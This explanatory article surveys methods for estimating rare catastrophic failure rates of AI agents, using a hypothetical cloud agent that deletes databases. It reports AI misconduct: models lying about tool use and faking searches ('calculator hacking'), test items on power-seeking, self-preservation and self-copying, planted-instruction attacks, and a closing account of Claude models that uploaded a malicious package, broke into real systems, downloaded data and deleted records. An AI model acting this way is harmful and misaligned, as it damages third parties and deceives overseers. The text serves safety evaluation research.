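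The estimate is right on average however the company groups the runs, but with a poor grouping it is no more precise than plain sampling. The 500 copies share ten histories, so they provide less information than 500 independent runs. The company would have to save the whole simulated cloud system at each checkpoint and restore it for every copy, which is feasible. Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety-related text, such as toxic stories, and used the model's internal activations to judge which outputs were promising.

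For long tasks, changing the mix of tasks seems more practical than altering the agent. The company then gives each run a single weight before the agent starts, so the length of the run doesn't affect it. But the agent still behaves normally on each task, so if it makes a particular mistake only once in a million attempts at even the most dangerous task, the company will need millions of runs to see it.

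### When nothing leads up to the failure

Methods that approach a failure gradually need some sign that a run is getting closer to it. For excessively long responses, length is such a sign, because a response has to pass 5,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. There may be no such sign before an agent deletes a production database. An agent that confuses two names can perform 40 harmless actions and then a disastrous one, and its run looks the same as a correct one until the last command.

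If the company invented a score that gave points for steps such as connecting to a live system or requesting permission to delete, subset simulation could concentrate on runs that look dangerous but seldom end badly. A careful agent might take all of these steps and then ask for confirmation, while the confused agent sees no reason for caution.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) show in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* how well a graded score can work. They estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories continues one fixed opening with very hard-to-read text. Their score was a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. At each step, their method cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors high scores. They repeated this with increasingly strong preferences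 for difficult text, then combined the runs in a way that corrects for those preferences.

With about 400 million generated tokens each, this method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. It also revealed an unexpected kind of failure, in which the model wrote a character's name as "Trurururu" and kept repeating "ru". Some estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so these are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. Dorman and colleagues note that for properties that are almost always absent, testers would first have to construct a substitute measure that varies smoothly.

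Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why a good substitute is hard to find. The ideal score for an unfinished run is the probability that it will end in failure. Before the first action, this probability is the failure rate itself, so anyone who could calculate the ideal score would not need the method. To learn a score from past runs, testers need examples of failure, which they lack. *SCARCE* (2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) look for a graded measure in the model's internal activations instead.

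Yang and colleagues' own method separates the yes-or-no definition of the failure from the signal that guides the search. They retrain a copy of the model to increase a chosen signal, then use the copy as the proposal for importance sampling. A penalty during training keeps the copy close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay stable. For the cloud agent, the signal could be the probability the model assigns to the live database's name when it writes a deletion command. This probability can rise from 10^-9 to 10^-6 in training even if the agent still writes the correct name every time, so it can show progress toward the failure before the agent's visible behavior changes.

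This method has produced the strongest results so far for very rare events. Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10^-9. The easiest events to verify concerned whether particular tokens were present. For those with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training it required. Dorman and colleagues' method found no cases of some of the events with probabilities below 10^-5.

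So a rate of 10^-9 is measurable in principle. But the two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading agent, and the events were much simpler than the loss of a database. For events rarer than 10^-7 on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. With that much error, an estimate of 10^-9 could mean one lost database every 100 years or one every six years.

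### Failures the proposal misses

Importance sampling can also give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. This can happen when the proposal distribution produces one kind of failure often and another hardly ever. The apparent precision can hide the error from the company, which makes it more dangerous.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 10^-4, of which 2 × 10^-5 comes from confused names and 8 × 10^-5 from instructions attackers planted in files. Under the company's proposal, name confusions happen in one run in ten, but planted instructions succeed in only one run in a million. In 900 runs, the company sees about 90 failures with equal weights. It reports a rate of 2 × 10^-5 with an estimated error of about 10%, but the true rate is five times higher.

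The estimate is still right on average, but only because about one such test in 1,100 would greatly overestimate the rate. In that test, a planted instruction would succeed, and this single failure, with a weight of 80, would raise the estimate to about 9%, roughly 900 times the true rate. The other tests would all give nearly the same wrong answer. They would also lack the usual warning sign, very uneven weights, because the failures that cause it would not appear in their samples.

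Mixing some normal cases into the proposal, as Kim and colleagues do, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, but the chance of seeing a planted instruction succeed in 900 runs is still under 1%. The company can also use several proposals built on different ideas about what might go wrong, though these find only failures that somebody thought of or that resemble failures already seen.

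Plain sampling provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's ideas. If the company runs 50,000 ordinary tasks, its estimate of 2 × 10^-5 implies one failure on average, while the true rate of 10^-4 implies five. Four or more failures would be strong evidence against the estimate, and at the true rate the chance of seeing that many is about 73%. The check becomes less practical as failures become rarer. If the estimate were 2 × 10^-8 and the true rate 10^-7, the check would take 50 million ordinary tasks, more than the 30 million failure-free tasks that would demonstrate the agent's target directly.

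## Estimating rates below anything observed

The cloud company may finish its tests without seeing any catastrophic actions, even if it focused on the tasks it considers most dangerous. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the true rate could be anywhere below it. To estimate the rate itself, the company needs more information than a list of passed tests. It could look at how close the agent came to failing, or at the calculations inside the model.

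### Extrapolating from near misses

Hydrologists have a similar problem when they use a century of records to estimate how high a river will rise once in 1,000 years. They use extreme value theory, whose central theorem describes the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of this largest value, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. One is for quantities with a fixed upper bound, and another is for heavy tails. The third, the Gumbel family, lies between them and is for tails that thin out roughly exponentially.

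Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this theory to language models. Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single sampled response to that query shows the behavior. Two queries that both passed a test might have elicitation probabilities of 10^-3 and 10^-12, a difference that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

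They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 10^-9 has a score of −3.0, 10^-3 has −1.9 and one half has 0.4. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability.

If the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is approximately a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

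ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a.

In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is below 1.

Suppose the cloud company measures elicitation probabilities on 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the fitted line passes through 10^-8 for one task in 100 and 10^-6 for one task in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it falls by a quarter again each time the tasks become ten times rarer.

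| One task in | Exponent | Elicitation probability it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 10^-8 (tested) |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10^-6 (tested) |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 4.2 × 10^-4 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 1.3% |

Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. With 10 million tasks a year, the company should expect its most dangerous task of the year to have about a 1.3% chance of ending in a deletion. The behavior frequency is the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, such as the one task in a million above 0.3%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each of them once:

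1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n).

The aggregate risk matters most to the company. Adding up the probabilities along the whole line gives about 0.3 expected catastrophic actions a year, or a 26% chance of at least one. The expected rate is 3 × 10^-8 per task, which meets the agent's target of 10^-7. The average over the 1,000 tested tasks is lower, about 1.7 × 10^-9, because about 96% of the forecast risk comes from the extrapolated part of the line.

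The forecast is very sensitive to the highest test results. If the line passed through 10^-5 instead of 10^-6 at one task in 1,000, the forecast for the year's most dangerous task would be 17%, and if it passed through 10^-7, the forecast would be 0.008%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test.

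Elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. To measure a probability of 10^-8 by repetition, the company would have to run a single task hundreds of millions of times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one fixed harmful sentence and calculating its probability from the model's output probabilities. The company could similarly track the probability that its agent writes the live database's name in a deletion command, but this would miss every other way of destroying the data.

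### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

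Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a company to release an agent it should have held back.

The average errors below are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

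| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above one half | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell by 0.68 when the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. The forecasts of how many queries exceed a threshold are more impressive. They were typically off by a factor of six, even though Jones and colleagues made them only when queries above the threshold were so rare that the evaluation set was not expected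 to contain one.

A fixed sentence represents only a narrow part of harmful help, so a second, smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used complete answers, sampling 100 or 500 per query and counting those that contained a key term. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17, although these probabilities were much larger to begin with.

The rows on misaligned choices come from a test of power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option. The error of 0.06 pools all three kinds of behavior and includes many cases that were easy to forecast. When no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned option more likely than not, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28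 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

These deployment sets were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. The cloud company would have to extrapolate over four, from 1,000 tasks to 10 million a year. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The added distance on the plot is small, but a tail that looks straight over three orders of magnitude can bend over the next three. In an experiment on choosing between models for red-teaming, their forecasts were somewhat too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation. A tail that gradually bends downward would produce this pattern. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but other tails may not bend the same way.

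Angell and colleagues made forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates, which measure the probability of any harmful answer and not just one sentence. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 queries in all, and used 30% of them to forecast the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

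1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will. Angell and colleagues report that their forecasts closely matched the results for the held-out queries.

This test was much easier than the company's problem because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the random split left rewordings of nearly every request in both. The formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold that no evaluation query exceeded, unless someone first extends F with a fitted tail. But the two approaches complement each other, since importance sampling can supply the realistic elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found difficult to measure.

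### A failure mode missing from the sample

Extrapolating from a fitted line requires assuming that the rarest failures arise in the same way as the near misses in the test. Similarly, a century of river levels can support a forecast of the 1,000-year flood if rain causes that flood, but not if a dam bursts upstream.

Suppose the company's 1,000 test tasks contain only one source of danger, similarly named databases, and produce the line described above. In actual use, one task in 100,000 also includes a file with an attacker's instructions, and the agent obeys them half the time. These cases add

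10^-5 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-6 failures per task,

or 50 catastrophic actions a year. The forecast was 0.3.

There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test tasks contains such a file. The ten highest scores could then lie perfectly on the line, so a good fit would not reveal the problem. Even with 100,000 test tasks, the company would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they did not study changes in the mix of queries between testing and use.

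The company can reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each kind of danger it knows about. For planted instructions, for example, it would test a few thousand tasks that contain them, fit a line to the results, and weight the forecast by how often such tasks occur. This doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of. A forecast from one line is therefore best read as the rate of failures whose near misses are in the sample, so it is closer to a lower estimate of the total rate than to an upper bound.

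### Estimating the rate from the model's internals

An estimate that doesn't rely on examples could in principle include failures that no test has come close to producing. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has pursued this idea for several years. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model, a distribution of inputs, and a grader, which is a neural network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The model and the grader together form one larger network, and the task is to estimate how often that network outputs 1 on inputs from the distribution.

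A network transforms a list of numbers layer by layer. Instead of running it on particular inputs, the simplest version of the method follows a whole distribution through it:

1. Describe the inputs by the average of each number and by how each pair of numbers varies together.
2. Calculate the same averages and pairwise relations for the next layer, and treat its numbers as if they followed a normal distribution.
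3. Repeat this up to the last layer and read off the probability of a 1.

The estimated probability can be positive even if nobody has found an input that causes a catastrophe. But each step discards information about the true distribution, and for rare events that information can be decisive.

The Center's own example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the grader reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 particular respects at once, and a separate feature inside the model is responsible for each. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

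(1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

If the features always occur together, the probability is 10^-2. An activation rate of 1% for each feature is consistent with both probabilities and any value in between.

Checking pairs of features may not be enough for an accurate estimate. Suppose the 20 features are independent except that one input in a million has a property that activates all of them. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^-6, but any two features are active together on about 1.01 inputs in 10,000 instead of 1.00. A method that keeps only averages and pairwise relations could easily treat this difference as negligible, and its estimate would be far too low. Such joint activation is quite plausible in a trained model, because training can make many features respond to the same kind of situation.

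The Alignment Research Center identifies a related flaw in estimating layer by layer. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The network always outputs 1, but a method that doesn't track how the first result was computed treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of that output. The Center concludes that a better method would have to model all the layers together.

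If the method considers only internal states that some real input could produce, it has to find a catastrophic input before it can give a probability above zero. If it also allows impossible states, it can be badly wrong about a network that checks its own calculations for consistency. Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are also computationally infeasible. The Center hopes only for an estimate good enough to reveal a model that would sometimes deliberately cause a catastrophe.

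### Experiments on small models

Wu and Hilton tested early versions of these ideas on language models with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed the models random sequences, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they measured by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times.

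"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of importance sampling with two methods that extrapolate from activations. The simpler extrapolation method fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the last activations from each input into a part that pushes the model toward the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. From 65,536 inputs this gives 2^32 combinations, as many as the full reference sample, and QLD counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is right if the two parts are independent of each other.

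Importance sampling outperformed extrapolation, and both outperformed plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible for the most worrying failures.

The ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. Their measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows when testing a new model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same three models with a measure that can handle zeros and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

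They added a method that adapts subset simulation to activations instead of text. It measures severity by how close the target token comes to being the top choice, and it requires the changed activations to remain plausible under a distribution fitted to real ones.

| Penalty for errors | Most accurate method |
|---|---|
| Equal for overestimates and underestimates | The new method on the one- and four-layer models, and roughly a tie with QLD on the two-layer model |
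| Much larger for underestimates | QLD |

Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. QLD did well under the second penalty because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

For a safety limit, the second penalty seems more appropriate, since underestimating the rate could lead to a customer losing its data, while overestimating it leads to extra testing for the company. But the bias isn't a dependable safety margin, because nobody knows in advance whether QLD would also overestimate the failure rate of a different model. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Their method can also count activations that no text would produce. And a four-layer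 model choosing a single token is very different from an agent deleting a database after 50 steps.

### Estimates for networks with random weights

After the 2024 experiments, Hilton's team moved to simpler networks with random weights, as Hilton recounts in the talk *Low probability estimation*. They wanted to know whether reasoning from the weights can outperform sampling at all. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the conjecture behind this work, which is that for any network architecture and level of precision, some method based on the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

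Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed a special case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Their method follows averages and pairwise relations through the network as before, but also tracks how groups of three or more numbers deviate from a normal distribution. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and when the required accuracy is high enough, one version reaches that accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

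Another test covered rare events, using networks with four hidden layers of width 256. With about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 × 10^-6, and beat every alternative down to almost 10,000 times lower.

This result is the best evidence so far that someone can calculate a rare event's probability without finding an example of it. It applies only to random networks with normally distributed inputs, and the method's advantage over sampling shrinks as the networks get deeper. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Comparing the amount of computation also makes the method look better than it is in practice, because the current programs often take longer to run than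 sampling.

Trained networks are harder, for the reason the 20 features illustrate. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method tracks the simplest deviations from a normal distribution, but in a trained network particular complicated deviations can matter much more. The researchers suspect that an estimator would need additional information about which complicated deviations to track, updated at each step of training, but they have not yet shown how to do this. The center's *Competing with sampling* also reports progress on trained networks with two layers, which are still tiny compared with the model behind the cloud agent.

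If the approach ever works for large models, developers could use it in training as well as testing. Ordinary training can reduce the probability of a disaster only if the training data includes examples of it or of something similar. A developer with a formula for the probability could adjust the weights to lower it directly. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the principle by training a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, though ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

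### Formal guarantees

A proof could replace the estimate with a firm upper bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, in a form other people can check.

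For the cloud company, the specification might be that every production database remains recoverable. The world model would describe the databases, backups and permissions, and what each command does to them. A verifier might then prove that no sequence of commands available to the agent can delete both a database and its backup.

Such a proof would cover every input the world model allows, including the planted instructions that the 1,000 test tasks missed, and it would hold however the agent behaved during testing. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, but engineers could hardly have made bridges this safe just by testing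 finished ones.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. They recommend using several world models, or a probability distribution over them, when a single model is too uncertain. The requirement to include all relevant effects is reasonable for a storage system with documented commands. It is much harder to meet for an agent that sends emails, because the world model would have to include what people do after reading them.

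A small doubt about the world model can outweigh a very strong proof. Suppose the company proves that the probability of losing a customer's data is at most 10^-12 per task, but there is a 1% chance that its world model omits a command that can erase backups. If that omission would lead to losses at 10^-7 per task, the overall rate is about

0.01 × 10^-7 = 10^-9,

which is the company's entire limit. A proof that is a thousand times stronger would leave this number practically unchanged, but a better check of the list of commands would reduce it.

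The specification can cause similar problems. "Recoverable" is fairly easy to define for a database, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is difficult to formalize in general. They also accept weaker guarantees where a proof is impossible, including an estimate of an upper bound that becomes reliable only as computation increases. Such an estimate would have many of the same problems as extrapolation.

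As of 2026, no agent built on a large language model appears to have a guarantee covering its behavior in an open environment. The 2024 paper sets out a research program rather than a finished system. The methods of Wu and colleagues don't yet extend to trained networks of any useful size, and they don't provide proofs about such networks.

Guarantees about the agent's surroundings are more realistic. The company can try to prove that a 30-day block on deleting backups holds no matter what commands the language model issues. The proof would remain valid after the company retrains the agent, as long as the permissions and storage software stay the same.

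## Whether behavior in tests matches behavior in use

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. It may behave differently for four reasons. Customers may submit different tasks from the ones in the tests. Simulated tools may respond differently from real ones. Some users will search for inputs that make the agent fail. And the agent may recognize a test and act differently because of it. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate of the test failure rate more precise, but doesn't correct for any of these differences.

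### A small share of unusual tasks

Suppose a share u of the agent's real tasks is unusual in some way that the tests don't reproduce. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − u) × p_ordinary + u × p_unusual.

If the cloud agent takes a catastrophic action on 10^-8 of ordinary tasks and on 10^-3 of unusual ones, and 0.1% of tasks are unusual, its overall probability of a catastrophic action is about 10^-8 + 10^-6 = 1.01 × 10^-6 per task. That is ten times the agent's target of 10^-7, and unusual tasks account for 99% of it. The agent would still have a 74% chance of completing 30 million ordinary tasks without a failure, which would seem to show that it meets the target.

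Testing the unusual tasks would take relatively few tests. To keep their contribution to the overall failure probability below 10^-7, the agent may fail on at most one in 10,000 of them, and 30,000 tests without a failure would show that it meets this limit. It is harder to find out which tasks are unusual and how common they are.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of how the mix of test inputs affects measured accuracy. A classifier recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, which either tester could have found by reweighting their results to that ratio.

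For rare failures, the wrong mix of test tasks can distort the estimate much more. If unusual tasks make up 0.1% of real use but only 0.01% of the tests, the cloud company will measure about a ninth of the true failure rate. Reweighting corrects this only if the company knows both shares, and the release may change the share in real use, since customers tend to give a more capable agent harder tasks.

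### Users who search for failures

Attackers can search for inputs that make an agent fail. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a file with a planted instruction to delete a live database, and the agent obeys one in a million versions of that instruction. If attackers chose versions at random, these tasks would add only 10^-11 to the failure rate. But an attacker can open an account, try versions on their own database until one works, and then use that version everywhere. If every planted instruction were the working version, these tasks would add 10^-5 to the failure rate, or 100 deletions a year at 10 million tasks a year.

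At ten cents a try, a million random tries would cost about $100,000. A well-designed search would cost much less, because models are sensitive to wording. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may put more resources into such a search than the developer's red team did.

For attacks, reporting how much effort a successful one takes seems more useful than reporting an average failure rate. The company could report, for example, that a skilled team with $100,000 and a month found no instruction that worked. But it can't turn this into a rate per task without guessing how many attackers would spend more.

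### Replaying real conversations

A developer can match its tests to ordinary use by building them from records of that use. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how well it works. The researchers take a user's conversation with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next response. Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, the share of bad responses is itself a forecast of their rate after release.

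The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used a grading model to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later, on April 20, 2026. Nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, even though they came after the release.

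The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of disallowed content that both methods cover, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four. The researchers reconstructed the predictions for the other nine afterward.

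OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of behavior rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

But the simulation did not significantly outperform the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most for a release decision, but the comparison favors the simulation because it includes only behaviors for which the simple forecast was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before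 release which behaviors those will be.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both the strengths and the weaknesses of the method. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Old model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
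| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, whereas using the old model's rate as the forecast would have given a figure only about three times too low. Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were underestimates. Underestimates are much worse than overestimates for a company that relies on such forecasts to stay below a limit.

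### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast / observed = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate).

The first factor measures how much the users' conversations changed. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so apart from sampling noise, it measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real one.

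Without the second factor, the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have multiplied the error on calculator hacking by at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their tests ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. This is encouraging because developers can fix their software, whereas they can't control what users ask. But the mismatch hid most of the calculator hacking, and the researchers could measure this only because GPT-5.4 was already in use.

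The rate in use also changes over time. For the typical behavior, a single model's rate varied more in the weeks after its release than the rate changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation. The average error was a factor of 2.44 when the simulation used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data. The cloud agent's customers would find this harder, because companies rarely publish records of their database administration.

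### Simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on files and services that keep changing. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the agent's tools. Using this method, they had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the older GPT-5.4.

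The imitating model could see what the tools had returned in the original run. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses and read from network services without changing anything. A judge model tested realism by trying to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in actual use.

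This is a good result, but an average can't rule out rare differences. If 1% of the simulated runs were obviously fake and the rest were perfect, the judge would also choose the simulated run 49.5% of the time. Suppose the cloud agent deletes a live database only when a storage service stops responding halfway through a command. A simulation in which the service never failed this way would look real in almost every run but would never trigger the deletion. The example is realistic, since Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

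### The detection floor

OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate of 5 × 10^-6. If a replayed message counts as one task, an agent that took catastrophic actions at this rate would take 50 a year. The cloud agent's target of 10^-7 is 50 times lower than this rate, and the stricter target that allows for common causes, 1.7 × 10^-8, is about 300 times lower.

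The floor is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind would have to occur in about one response in 35,000 to be almost certain of appearing at least ten times in their sample of 700,000. They assumed their audit would notice anything that appeared that often. A failure with a rate just below one in 35,000 could occur nearly 290 times a year in the cloud agent.

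The company could lower the floor by replaying more tasks, but even 10 million replays without a failure, a full year's worth, would only bring the 95% upper bound down to 3 × 10^-7. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying dangerous conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They acknowledge that this wouldn't reveal failures that only a new tool or ability makes possible, because old conversations may not trigger them.

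### Claude models that attacked real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to find a secret on a fictional target's computers. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products, as is usual in such exercises.

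Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched that of the fictional company in the exercise. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

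Anthropic first described three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it no longer took Mythos 5's statements at face value. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

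Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. It abandoned the original route in every run only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

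These results complicate any test whose outcome depends on what the model takes its surroundings to be. If b is the share of tasks that the model treats as simulated, then

failure rate = b × rate when treated as simulated + (1 − b) × rate when treated as real.

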